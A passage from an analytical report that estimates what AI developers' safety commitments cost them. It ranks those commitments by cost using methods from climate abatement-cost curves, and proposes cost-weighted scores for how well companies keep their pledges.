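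Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that legal liability and customers' demand for trustworthy AI already give each company reason enough to be careful (Thomas, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, 2026). In other words, he thinks B is large enough for safety to pay for itself. His example was Meta's Muse agent, which the company held back for several months. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote (quoted in Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). The example shows that a company can delay alone, but Meta earns most of its money from advertising and had fewer AI customers to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic.

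An agreement between competitors may also be illegal. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* notes that authorities could treat a joint slowdown as a cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. Amodei had asked for permission under antitrust law. Thomas reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation.

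The suspicion has an economic basis. In the payoff table, a joint delay costs each developer $50 million, but it could instead make them money. Some new models, such as GPT-5, don't earn back their research costs. If every developer released models less often, they could all spend less on research and keep selling their existing models. UA.News cites the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that a slowdown would benefit developers for this reason. J would then be negative, and the burden would fall on customers, who would wait longer for better models. A regulator would have to decide whether the added safety was worth that wait, and it couldn't treat the companies' willingness to slow down as proof that doing so costs them money.

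A law avoids the cartel problem and makes p close to 1 for every company it covers. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on its own, with an exemption for safety research. If the wait delayed each new generation by its full length and rivals did nothing similar, 14 days would cost Anthropic $220 million to $420 million per generation, and 60 to 90 days would cost $800 million to $2.1 billion. If all its rivals had to wait too, the longer period would cost Anthropic less than $100 million. The true costs are probably lower in every case, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait.

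Qi's claim that mandatory delays backfire depends on the algebraic error, so it isn't a sound argument against such a law. Freedom Bunker quotes other objections from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He warns that the plan relies entirely on a trustworthy regulator, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect incumbents.

An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead over them at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. A single 90-day wait fits within that lead, so by the formula it should cost American developers little. But the wait would apply again to each major advance. If Chinese developers didn't slow down, American ones would use up their lead after two to six generations. The lead might last longer, since Chinese developers distill some of their models from American ones and would have less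 to copy.

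## Putting commitments in order of cost

Most commitments can be ranked roughly by cost, as long as their costs are in the same unit and cover the same period. A promise to delay a release has no fixed place in the ranking, because its cost depends so much on whether rivals wait too.

### The estimates side by side

The table lists the commitments from cheapest to most expensive, ordered by the middle of each range (the square root of low × high, because many of the ranges are wide). The figures measure lost gross profit, spending or displaced computing, and are for Anthropic unless the row names OpenAI. The shares are of annual revenue, taken as a little under $70 billion for Anthropic (four times its third-quarter revenue) and about $70 billion for OpenAI, as reported in September.

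| Commitment | Unit | Low–high | Share of annual revenue | Evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests alongside the developer's own | Model | $0.1m–$2m | Under 0.01% | Task costing | Computing lent to the testers |
| System card on release day | Launch | $0.3m–$9m | Up to 0.01% | Task costing | Whether the launch has to wait for it |
| 30-day delay, rivals also delay | Event | $17m–$33m | 0.02–0.05% | Company accounts | Whether rivals really wait |
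| Limits on surveillance and weapons | Year | $70m–$210m | 0.1–0.3% | Court declarations | How many private customers left |
| Two-week training pause | Event | $40m–$1bn | 0.1–1.5% | Computing costs | How many chips stopped, and what they did instead |
| Shelving the best model (OpenAI) | Event | $110m–$550m | 0.2–0.8% | Reported revenue | Sales of the substitute model |
| Filters on customers' requests | Year | $130m–$800m | 0.2–1.2% | Published overheads | How many blocked customers leave |
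| Chips promised to Superalignment (OpenAI) | Year | $90m–$1.4bn | 0.7–11% of 2025 revenue | Estimated chip numbers | What "20%" meant |
| Ban on Chinese-owned customers | Year | $90m–$1.5bn | 0.1–2.2% | Executive's statement | How much they would be spending now |
| Storing prompts for 30 days | Year | $330m–$620m | 0.5–0.9% | Spending data and guesses | What Fable would have sold |
| 30-day delay, rivals keep going | Event | $450m–$850m | 0.7–1.3% | Company accounts | How much profit depends on the newest model |
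| Strong protection of model weights | Year | $280m–$1.4bn | 0.4–2.1% | Mostly invented inputs | How much it slows research |
| Starting pretraining six weeks late, rivals keep going | Event | $600m–$1.1bn | 0.9–1.6% | Company accounts | Whether the release slips as much |
| Monitoring of AI agents (OpenAI) | Year | $0.5bn–$2.5bn | 0.7–3.6% | Published overhead | How much activity it covers |
| 6% of research computing for safety | Year | $0.9bn–$2.1bn | 1.3–3.1% | One week's disclosure | Whether that week was typical |

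The delay figures leave out customers who move to a rival and stay there.

The shares also depend on the period used to measure revenue. thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the 12 months to September at $35 billion, about half the annualised third-quarter figure. Using the $35 billion figure would nearly double all the Anthropic percentages without changing their order. The choice matters more for older estimates. The $200 million in lost sales to Chinese-owned companies was at least 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue but only 0.3% of its annualised third-quarter revenue.

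### Costs per event and costs per year

The order in the table isn't yet a ranking, because some rows are costs per year and others are costs per event. To compare them, an analyst has to estimate how often each event will happen:

Expected cost per year = cost per event × occasions per year × chance that the commitment is triggered on each occasion

The next table assumes that Anthropic launches four important models a year and that tests trigger a 30-day delay at one launch in twenty. Both assumptions are invented. The table also assumes one training pause a year, which is roughly in line with what happened in 2026.

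| Promise | Cost each time | Expected times a year | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card on release day | $0.3m–$9m | 4 | $1m–$36m |
| 30-day delay if a test finds a dangerous capability | $450m–$850m | 0.2 | $90m–$170m |
| Two-week training pause after a security failure | $40m–$1bn | 1 | $40m–$1bn |
| 30 days of outside testing before every launch | $450m–$850m | 4 | $1.8bn–$3.4bn |

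Two of these promises involve the same delay at the same cost, but one is twenty times as expensive over a year because it applies to every launch, while the other is conditional. An analyst who ignored the probabilities would rank them equal. The analyst would also estimate that the conditional promise costs about half as much as a year of safety research, when its expected cost is closer to a tenth.

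One-off spending needs a similar conversion. A secure building that lasts 15 years should count as 15 annual charges, including interest.

### Ranking when the ranges overlap

The simplest approach is to sort the commitments into tiers, each ten times as expensive as the one below. System cards and outside tests that cause no delay mostly cost less than $10 million a year. OpenAI's monitoring, Anthropic's safety research and a month of outside testing before every launch each have a middle estimate above $1 billion. Most of the rest fall between $100 million and $1 billion, and their ranges overlap too much to rank them exactly.

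Even when cost tiers are broad, a commitment may not fit into just one. The Maclean's article *Canadian climate change regulations* describes low-, medium- and high-cost ways to cut emissions, and places carbon capture in both the medium and high tiers because its cost varies by project. Protecting model weights is also hard to place because its cost ranges from $280 million to $1.4 billion.

Within a tier, an analyst can estimate the probability that one commitment costs more than another. A computer draws a cost at random from each range thousands of times and counts how often the first is higher. If both costs follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, a formula gives the same answer:

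P(A > B) = Φ[(ln a − ln b) / √(s_A² + s_B²)]

Here a and b are the middle estimates, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The width of each range is s = ln(high/low)/3.29, if the true cost has a 5% chance of being below the low estimate and a 5% chance of being above the high one.

Anthropic's 30-day delay with rivals advancing has an estimated cost of $450 million to $850 million, with a middle estimate of about $620 million and a width of 0.19. Its two-week training pause has an estimated cost of $40 million to $1 billion, with a middle estimate of about $200 million and a width of 0.98. The formula gives Φ(1.13), or an 87% chance that the delay costs more than the pause.

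That probability depends on the assumed distribution of costs within each range. If every dollar amount within each range is equally likely, the pause's middle estimate rises to $520 million and the probability falls to 64%. There isn't enough data to say which distribution is right. The delay probably costs more in either case, unless the pause also makes the next model a month late, which would make the pause cost at least as much as the delay.

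A simulation can also go wrong if it treats related costs as independent. *A marginal abatement cost curve for material efficiency accounting for uncertainty*, by Dunant, Skelton and colleagues, estimates cost distributions for four ways to use less steel in the UK. Each calculation uses one steel price for all four, because otherwise the model could combine a high price for one measure with a low price for another.

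The estimated cost of a delay to an AI developer depends on its gross margin, which is uncertain. A 30-day delay costs Anthropic $450 million to $850 million and a six-week delay costs it $600 million to $1.1 billion, so the ranges overlap. If an analyst draws a cost from each range independently, with all values equally likely, the shorter delay costs more in 16% of draws, which is impossible if everything else is equal. Using the same gross margin for both delays in each draw removes this error.

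No published data exists for some inputs, such as how much security slows research. Structured expert judgement can fill the gap. In a widely used method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts give a low, middle and high estimate for the unknown quantity. They do the same for test questions whose answers the organiser already knows or soon will. Experts get more weight if their ranges on the test questions are narrow but still contain the right answers about as often as they should.

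Suppose three experts put the chance that weight security costs more than customer filters at 80%, 60% and 30%. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 57%. If the experts instead get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 based on their answers to test questions, it rises to 69%. Useful test questions might cover a developer's next quarterly revenue or a new model's share of business spending. But the people who know most about these costs often work for developers, and they could answer the test questions honestly while slanting the estimate that matters to their employer.

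### Which orderings hold up

Paperwork is cheaper than delay under any plausible assumptions. Even if the delay estimates were ten times too high, one day's delay would cost Anthropic more than a year of complying with New York's law as first drafted. If nothing else changes, a longer delay costs more than a shorter one, and delaying alone costs more than delaying with rivals.

Changing the assumed profit margin changes the delay estimates but hardly affects their rank. FutureSearch, a research company, says that OpenAI's margins stayed above 50% across its whole business in 2025, although they were lower on its frontier models. At a 50% margin instead of Epoch's 30%, a month's delay at OpenAI's August revenue would cost about $300 million instead of $180 million, which would keep it in the same tier.

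Where safety research ranks depends much more on how scarce chips are. Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt* quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who estimates that computing costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and earns Anthropic up to $50 million. At the peak, that is $3 to $5 of revenue for each dollar of computing. If safety research displaced customers at that rate, $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion of computing would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $8 billion in sales. If Anthropic had booked more chips than it could use, the same research would cost almost nothing. Safety research could therefore be the most expensive commitment in the first table or one of the cheapest.

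The order within the $100 million to $1 billion tier could also change easily. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons rank below its ban on Chinese-owned customers, but would rank above it if the chief financial officer's forecast of multiple billions in lost revenue proved right. Customer filters would rank above weight security if the filters drove away many ordinary users and security didn't slow research.

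### What climate economists learned from ranking by price

Economists have used marginal abatement cost curves for decades to rank measures against climate change by cost. Each measure is a block on a chart, arranged from cheapest to most expensive. The block's height is the cost of avoiding a tonne of emissions, and its width is the number of tonnes the measure could avoid. The World Bank's *What you need to know about abatement costs and decarbonisation* (2023) explains that someone with a fixed budget cuts emissions most by choosing the measures with the lowest cost per tonne.

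McKinsey's *A cost curve for greenhouse gas reduction* (2007) calculated the cost of each measure as the extra annual operating cost, including depreciation, minus any savings, divided by the emissions avoided. A measure that saves enough energy has a negative cost. C, the commercial cost of a commitment, can also be negative, but safety has no common unit like the tonne of emissions. A ranking by C therefore shows which commitment costs a developer least, but not which one provides the most safety per dollar.

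Taylor (2012), in *The ranking of negative-cost emissions reduction measures*, found that ranking by cost per tonne fails for measures that make money. In one comparison, insulating a home saves £15.41 for each megawatt-hour of energy saved, whether the home uses gas or electric heating. The gas home avoids 51.8 kg of carbon and the electric home 124.1 kg, so the cost per tonne is −£297 for gas and −£124 for electricity. The gas home therefore ranks higher, even though it makes the same profit and avoids less than half as much carbon.

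Taylor proves that no other single score based on those two numbers can satisfy both an investor who wants profit and an environmentalist who wants lower emissions. He proposes sorting the measures into groups instead. One measure beats another if it is at least as good on both counts and better on at least one. The top group contains every measure that no other measure beats. He then removes those measures and repeats the test on the rest to get the second group, and so on. Measures in the same group share a rank.

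His objection would affect a ranking by dollars per unit of risk reduced, but not a ranking by C alone, which doesn't involve dividing by a benefit. If two promises each earn a developer $10 million and one prevents twice as much harm as the other, dividing by harm prevented would rank the more protective promise lower.

*Marginal abatement cost curves* (Kesicki and Ekins, 2012) lists other faults in the curves, including double counting, inconsistent baselines, missing side benefits, poor treatment of uncertainty and no allowance for changes over time. An earlier paper, *Marginal abatement cost (MAC) curves* (Strachan and Kesicki, 2011), found that simplistic use of the curves had been misleading in climate policy.

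Most of these faults can also appear in a ranking of safety commitments. The cost of one commitment often depends on which others the developer keeps. If an outside test and a security upgrade each take 30 days and run at the same time, they delay the release by 30 days in total. If they run one after the other, the second delay costs about a fifth less than the first because the release premium has already shrunk. For Anthropic, the first delay would cost $450 million to $850 million and the second $360 million to $670 million. Whichever delay the analyst counts second looks cheaper, although the total is the same.

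Dunant and colleagues corrected for a similar overlap between smaller cars and lighter car bodies. If every driver chose a smaller car, making bodies lighter would avoid at most 88% of the carbon it otherwise could. The correction reduced the total carbon their four measures could avoid by 8%, or by 15% when they included emissions from driving.

Costs also change faster in AI than in most of the industries climate economists study. For example, a ranking made before Anthropic's classifiers became cheaper would now put them in the wrong place. The estimates also use different baselines, since the delay estimates compare Anthropic with rivals that keep advancing, while the training-pause estimate is based on the cost of the idle chips.

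The National Academies' *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011), a workshop summary, warns that these curves create the illusion that people will use up every cheap option before trying the next one. AI developers don't strictly follow the order of cost either. Anthropic dropped its rule on storing prompts, which would have cost $330 million to $620 million a year, and kept its cheaper limits on surveillance and weapons. But it then postponed pretraining, at a likely cost of $600 million to $1.1 billion.

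### Why the same promise costs companies different amounts

A single ranking also does not show differences between developers. In the hypothetical example below, a market leader, a smaller follower and a diversified technology company each delay a model by 30 days while their rivals release on schedule. The leader starts 20 days ahead, so it is behind for only 10 days, while the other two are behind for all 30.

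| | Leader | Follower | Diversified company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss even if rivals waited | $80m | $10m | $50m |
| Loss for each day behind | $15m | $5m | $15m |
| Loss before any recovery | $230m | $160m | $500m |
| Recovered through other businesses | None | None | $150m |
| Final loss | $230m | $160m | $350m |
| Annual revenue | $70bn | $5bn | $400bn |
| Loss as a share of revenue | 0.3% | 3.2% | 0.1% |

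The diversified company loses the most money but the smallest share of its revenue. The follower loses the least money, but that loss is the largest share of revenue and could make it harder for the company to raise money or pay for its next model.

Google, for example, could recover some of the loss elsewhere. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026), Google invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power, resells Claude and competes with it. If Google delayed a Gemini model and some customers bought Claude instead, Google could earn part of the money back. It could also use the spare chips for its search engine or rent them to cloud customers.

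A diversified company also has more to lose from a rushed release than a start-up with no other business. Alphabet's share price, for example, fell after it rushed out Bard in 2023. If extra testing prevents even a small chance of a similar fall, B is large, and a delay may cost the company nothing overall.

Fixed costs favour large companies. Compliance work costing $700,000 a year is about 0.001% of Anthropic's revenue but 1.4% of revenue for a start-up that earns $50 million. The cost of promising a percentage of computing power grows with the company, so the burden depends more on whether the company has spare chips than on its size.

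A low cost per day doesn't guarantee a low total either. *Where in the world is it cheapest to cut carbon emissions?* makes a similar point about countries, which can have a low cost for each extra tonne avoided but a high total cost, or the reverse. The follower in the example loses $5 million for each day it is behind, a third of the leader's rate. But if it had fewer safety staff and needed 60 days to finish the same tests, its total loss would be about $320 million, more than the leader's.

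## Adherence scores weighted by cost

An analyst who has estimated the cost of each commitment can use those estimates to weight an adherence score, which summarises how many of its commitments a developer has kept. If the score counts every commitment equally, failing to publish a system card lowers it as much as breaking a promise to delay a release, although the delay can cost the developer hundreds of times more than the card. A cost-weighted score counts each commitment in proportion to what it costs to keep.

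### How the published scores weight their items

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight promises of 2023. It split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. The average company scored 53% (the published abstract gives 52%). OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%.

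Each indicator is worth one point, so promises with more indicators have more influence on the score. Public reporting has seven indicators, or 23% of the total, while the security of model weights has three, or 10%. Reporting therefore counts more than twice as much as security, even though a report costs a few million dollars at most and strong security can cost hundreds of millions a year. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which the researchers attribute to market forces. Keeping that promise probably makes money, because describing a product's abilities is close to advertising.

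Weight security had the lowest average score. The abstract gives 17% and the results section 22.9%, but only 17% fits the reported company scores. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, three scored two points out of three, and none scored higher. The other two must have scored one point each, so the total is eight points out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

These scores measure what companies disclose. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public document, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero. The researchers used only material that the companies themselves had published, so Fortune's report that OpenAI had repeatedly refused chips to its Superalignment team would not have counted.

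The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practice more broadly. The institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains, and seven outside experts graded the companies on that evidence. Each expert decides how much an indicator matters within its domain, and the overall grade is the plain average of the six domain grades. Adherence to the Seoul commitments is one of ten indicators in the information sharing domain. If an expert weighted those ten equally, it would make up less than 2% of the overall grade. The index has no indicator for spending on securing model weights, because companies rarely disclose that spending.

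SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, rates the text of safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied 65 criteria to twelve companies, gave partial credit, and weighted each criterion by how much it matters for managing risk. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. An earlier set of the weights appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025). In that version, a company's protocol for deciding whether to go ahead counted for about 1.6% of the total, the same as having a risk committee of managers.

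A company could score well on SaferAI's ratings and then break its promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

The trackers of the Seoul commitments are simpler. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which signatories have published a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the companies when the deadline passed in February 2025. It found that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, and its top grade was a B− for Anthropic. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, while the number of signatories had grown to twenty. Publishing a framework costs a company much less than holding back a dangerous model, which the signatories also promised at Seoul.

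None of these scores weights an item by what it costs the developer.

### The weighted score

A cost-weighted score is a fraction:

Score = total cost of the commitments kept ÷ total cost of the commitments that came due

A commitment comes due when the situation it covers arises and the developer has to act on it or break it. A promise to publish a system card comes due at every launch, while a promise to delay comes due only if a test finds the dangerous capability. Commitments that haven't come due stay out of both totals, so developers don't earn credit for promises that don't affect them. In Wang and colleagues' study, the average for watermarking was 92%, partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and received the points anyway. The average among companies that did make them was 84%.

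Each promise should be weighted by the full commercial cost of keeping it, as the developer could have estimated it on the day it had to decide, because that cost was the developer's incentive to break the promise. A promise that was free or profitable to keep gets a weight of zero.

Suppose five promises cost $1 million, $1 million, $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion to keep, and each has come due once. Developer A breaks the two cheapest, while Developer B breaks only the most expensive.

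| Weighting | Weights | A's score | B's score | Effective number of promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 80% | 5 |
| Cost in millions | 1, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 99.8% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Logarithm of cost | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 82% | 64% | 3.9 |

The last column is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the total weight, a common measure of concentration. With cost weights, the billion-dollar promise has 90% of the weight, so the score depends almost entirely on whether that promise is kept.

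Logarithmic weights are a compromise in which each tenfold rise in cost adds one to the weight, so expensive promises count for more without dominating the score. But the scores depend on the unit of cost. If the analyst measures costs in thousands of dollars instead of millions, the weights become 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and A scores 69% and B 73%, which reverses their order. Raising each cost to a power between 0 and 1 avoids this problem because changing the unit multiplies every weight by the same number. With square roots, A scores 96% and B 32%, and A stays ahead for any power above about 0.1.

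Plain cost weights also keep a developer from improving its score by dividing an easy promise into many small ones. In an unweighted score, each part would earn its own points, much as the White House study's seven indicators for public reporting multiplied the points available for it. Dividing a $1 million promise into ten parts doesn't change its share of a cost-weighted score. With logarithmic weights, the effect again depends on the unit. The ten parts together would weigh 0 instead of 1 with costs in millions of dollars, and 30 instead of 4 with costs in thousands.

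### Which question each weighting answers

An unweighted score shows how often a developer keeps its commitments. A government office that needs routine reports would find this useful and should prefer B to A.

A cost-weighted score measures the share of the money at stake that the developer gave up to keep its commitments. It suits an investor or regulator worried about the rare decision in which keeping a commitment would cost a company a very large sum. The logarithmic score has a less definite meaning, but it is a reasonable summary for a reader who cares about both how often commitments were kept and how much money was at stake.

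Each of the three averages loses some of the information in the pattern of breaches. B's record fits a developer that keeps its promises up to some cost limit between $100 million and $1 billion. A's record is odd, because a company willing to lose $1 billion ought to be willing to lose $1 million. A may be careless about small promises, or the billion-dollar promise may have cost it much less than the analyst thinks, for example because engineering problems would have delayed the model anyway. The analyst should check the estimate for that promise before praising A for its score of 99.8%.

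### Expensive promises rarely come due

If a developer launches four important models a year and tests trigger a delay at one launch in twenty, as assumed earlier, its promise would require a delay about once every five years. Ten years would give about two chances to observe whether it keeps the promise.

Two kept promises prove little. Suppose that an observer begins with no idea how often the developer would break such a promise, and treats every breach rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). After n tests without a breach, the observer can be 95% sure that the rate is below

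1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1))

| Tests, all passed | Breach rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 78% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 5 | 39% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 58 | 5% |

A more trusting observer, who started out as confident as if the developer had already kept eight such promises, would put the limit lower, at 24% after two tests. But eight of the ten tests behind that figure would never have happened.

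Pooling the records of several developers gives more tests, but it requires assuming that the developers are alike. Cheaper promises are tested more often, although a company's reliability with system cards is weak evidence of what it would do with $600 million at stake. Outsiders can learn something from a company's preparation, such as whether it has given a named person the authority to stop a launch. Even so, estimates for the most expensive promises will remain highly uncertain for years.

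### Promises rewritten before they bind

Developer B can raise its score from 10% to 100% by deleting the billion-dollar promise a month before it comes due, because the developer will then have kept every promise still in force.

Something like this has happened, although no one has shown that a deleted promise was about to constrain the company that made it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause, and that Anthropic had done so most visibly, in its rewritten policy of February 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

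Anthropic's grades in the index did not show that it had given up what was probably its most expensive promise. Its overall score was 2.66, compared with 2.67 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−. The new framework may well be better in other ways, and the panel had gained a member.

Counting every revision as a breach would be too harsh. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* allows companies' approaches to evolve as the science does, so long as they publish their reasons. Some changes are improvements, and a company that lost points for any edit would keep outdated promises or make none. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or retreating from them.

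A workable rule is to hold each model to the version of the policy in force when the developer began training it. A company could still lower its standards for future models, but not for a model whose abilities it had already begun to see. Anthropic released its new policy in the same month it started using Mythos Preview internally, so under this rule a scorer would have judged Mythos by the old version. That version might not have required a pause either, but the scorer would have had to check.

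The rule has gaps, such as commitments dropped while still in draft. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and according to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded them on tests of cyber ability in July 2025. The final version, in August, left the thresholds out. Because a draft is not a promise in force, xAI broke no promise by dropping them. A scorer can list withdrawn promises separately, with their estimated cost and the date, and let readers judge them.

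### Hidden and partial breaches

Cost weights often put the most emphasis on the promises outsiders have the least evidence about, because several of the most expensive promises concern work inside the company. Outsiders notice if a system card is missing on launch day, but not if a safety team gets a tenth of the chips it was promised or a researcher keeps model weights on a laptop.

If b is the chance that a developer broke a promise, and q is the chance that a breach would have become public by now, then the chance that it broke the promise although nobody has reported a breach is

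b(1 − q) ÷ (1 − bq)

Suppose the prior chance of a breach, b, is 30% and no breach has been reported. If nine in ten breaches become public, the chance that one occurred falls to 4%. If only one in ten does, it falls only to 28%, so the clean record is almost no evidence that the commitment was kept. The Superalignment shortfall took about ten months to become public.

Scorers can avoid treating silence as compliance by recording each promise as kept, broken or unknown, and calculating the score twice, counting the unknowns first as broken and then as kept. If a developer has demonstrably kept the three cheapest promises in the example, and nobody can check the other two, its cost-weighted score lies between 1% and 100%. That range reflects what outsiders know, and the developer can narrow it by letting an auditor check the remaining promises.

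A partial breach needs fractional credit rather than a yes or no, and in a cost-weighted score the natural fraction is the share of the cost that the developer bore. If the release premium halves every three months, a developer that promised to wait 30 days and waited ten would get 36% of the credit, slightly more than a third because the first days cost the most. Wang and colleagues give scores of only zero or one and accept that this loses information, while SaferAI uses seven levels from 0% to 100%.

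However, weighting adherence by cost can overstate how much protection a developer has achieved. Security that covers nine of ten ways into a system may cost 90% as much as full coverage and still leave the model's weights open to theft. The score should give that developer 90% for effort, with a note that the protection failed.

### When the weight depends on rivals

A month's delay costs Anthropic about $620 million if its rivals keep releasing models and about $24 million if they all wait, using the middle of each range. Suppose a company keeps a promise to delay for a month and breaks another promise that would have cost $200 million. It scores 76% if its rivals kept releasing models and 11% if they all waited, although it behaved the same way in both cases.

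Using the cost expected on the day of the decision removes most of the luck from the score. If the company thought then that its rivals had a 50% chance of waiting, the delay had an expected cost of $322 million and the company scores 62%. The analyst has to guess those odds, but only for promises to delay or pause, which are few enough to examine one by one.

A company's size affects its score much less. The score divides the cost of the commitments the company kept by the cost of all its commitments, so size mostly cancels out. Size does matter when comparing two companies' records, and costs as a share of revenue are then the fairer measure.

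### Cost and harm

The most serious objection to cost weights is that the public cares about harm, and the cost of keeping a commitment may not reflect how much harm it prevents. Telling a government about a dangerous incident may take a day's work and prevent a disaster, while a ban on some group of customers may cost hundreds of millions and prevent very little harm.

The table adds invented figures for harm to the earlier example.

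| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Harm prevented | Cost per dollar of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1m | $500m | $0.002 |
| 2 | $1m | $5m | $0.20 |
| 3 | $10m | $50m | $0.20 |
| 4 | $100m | $20m | $5 |
| 5 | $1,000m | $100m | $10 |

Weighted by harm, A scores 25% and B 85%, the reverse of the cost-weighted result. Cost weighting penalises B's one breach more than any other, although that breach saved B ten times the value of the harm it allowed. Cost weighting also barely lowers A's score for breaking a promise that would have prevented $500 million of harm for $1 million.

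Cost weights help an observer judge what a developer is willing to give up, while harm weights help the observer judge how much the developer's breaches matter to everyone else. Multiplying the two together would produce a number that measures neither. SaferAI's weights, which are based on importance for managing risk, are approximate harm weights, and so are the judgements of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers.

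The last column of the table combines cost and harm into a price per dollar of harm prevented. A developer that keeps a promise shows that it was willing to pay at least that price, and one that breaks a promise shows that it wasn't. B was willing to pay $5 but not $10, which is consistent. A paid $10 for promise 5 but wouldn't pay a fifth of a cent for promise 1. A developer that valued safety consistently, whether a lot or a little, wouldn't make both decisions, so negligence explains A's behavior better than greed does. In practice, the harm figures would be far less certain than the costs, so an observer could apply this reasoning only to extreme cases like promise 1.

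### Overstated costs

A developer that earns credit for keeping expensive promises has a reason to exaggerate what they cost. A third developer that breaks the $100 million promise and keeps the other four scores 91%. If the promise it says cost $1 billion really cost $50 million, its true score is 38%. The unsupported claims that Anthropic lost billions by holding back Claude in 2022 show how large the uncertainty can be.

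A company that breaks a promise is instead tempted to understate what keeping it would have cost, because under this score a breach counts for less when the cost is small. In public, however, the company will probably want to claim that the cost would have been ruinous, and a scorer can hold it to that claim.

The best protection is to have outsiders estimate the costs by a fixed method before anyone knows whether the developer will keep the promise. When the range is wide, the scorer can use the low estimate for promises kept and the high one for promises broken. Suppose a company keeps a promise costing $450 million to $850 million and breaks one that would have cost $70 million to $210 million. This cautious method gives a score of 68%, while the generous method, which swaps the high and low estimates, gives 92%. Publishing both would show readers how much the score depends on the estimates.

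Weighting by cost also rewards inefficiency. Anthropic's classifiers are now much cheaper to run, so its promise to block dangerous requests earns much less credit, even though the protection may be just as good. That is correct if the score measures the temptation to break a commitment, since the company now has less reason to switch the classifiers off, but it would make no sense in a measure of safety.

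### Reporting each cost tier separately

Most of these problems are worse when a scorer has to produce a single number. A report could instead show the adherence record and the number of tests for each cost tier, as in this invented example.

| Cost of keeping the promise | Came due | Kept | Broken | Unknown | Withdrawn before due | Breach rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10m | 40 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 21% |
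| $10m–$100m | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 52% |
| $100m–$1bn | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 63% |
| Over $1bn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 95% |

The last column uses the same method as before and ignores the unknowns. If each promise in the first three tiers costs about $1 million, $30 million and $300 million respectively, this developer's cost-weighted score is 96%, and 73% of the weight comes from two tests. Counting the unknowns as broken lowers the score to 53%, and counting them as kept raises it to 98%. The 96% score does not show that the developer has never faced a billion-dollar test, or that it withdrew the one promise that could have produced one.

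The tiers also show where a penalty could change behaviour. Stelling and colleagues report that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. A fine of that size could make skipping a system card unprofitable, but it wouldn't deter a company that stood to gain $450 million.

A single score is useful because few people will read a table with seven columns. It also fits in a headline, and companies can compete on it. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kogen, which found that an older index of technology companies helped campaigners because it was easy to read and newsworthy.

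Two figures would keep most of the information and still fit in a headline: the cost of the most expensive promise a developer has demonstrably kept, and the cost of the cheapest it has broken. For B they are $100 million and $1 billion. For A they are $1 billion and $1 million, which shows that A's record needs explaining. The figures don't show how often either developer was tested, so they should link to the full table.

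Developers hold most of the missing data. Wang and colleagues praise a web page where Anthropic lists its public commitments and what it has done about each. If every developer kept such a page and added the date each commitment came due, outsiders could fill in much of the table, and an auditor could check the entries outsiders can't see.
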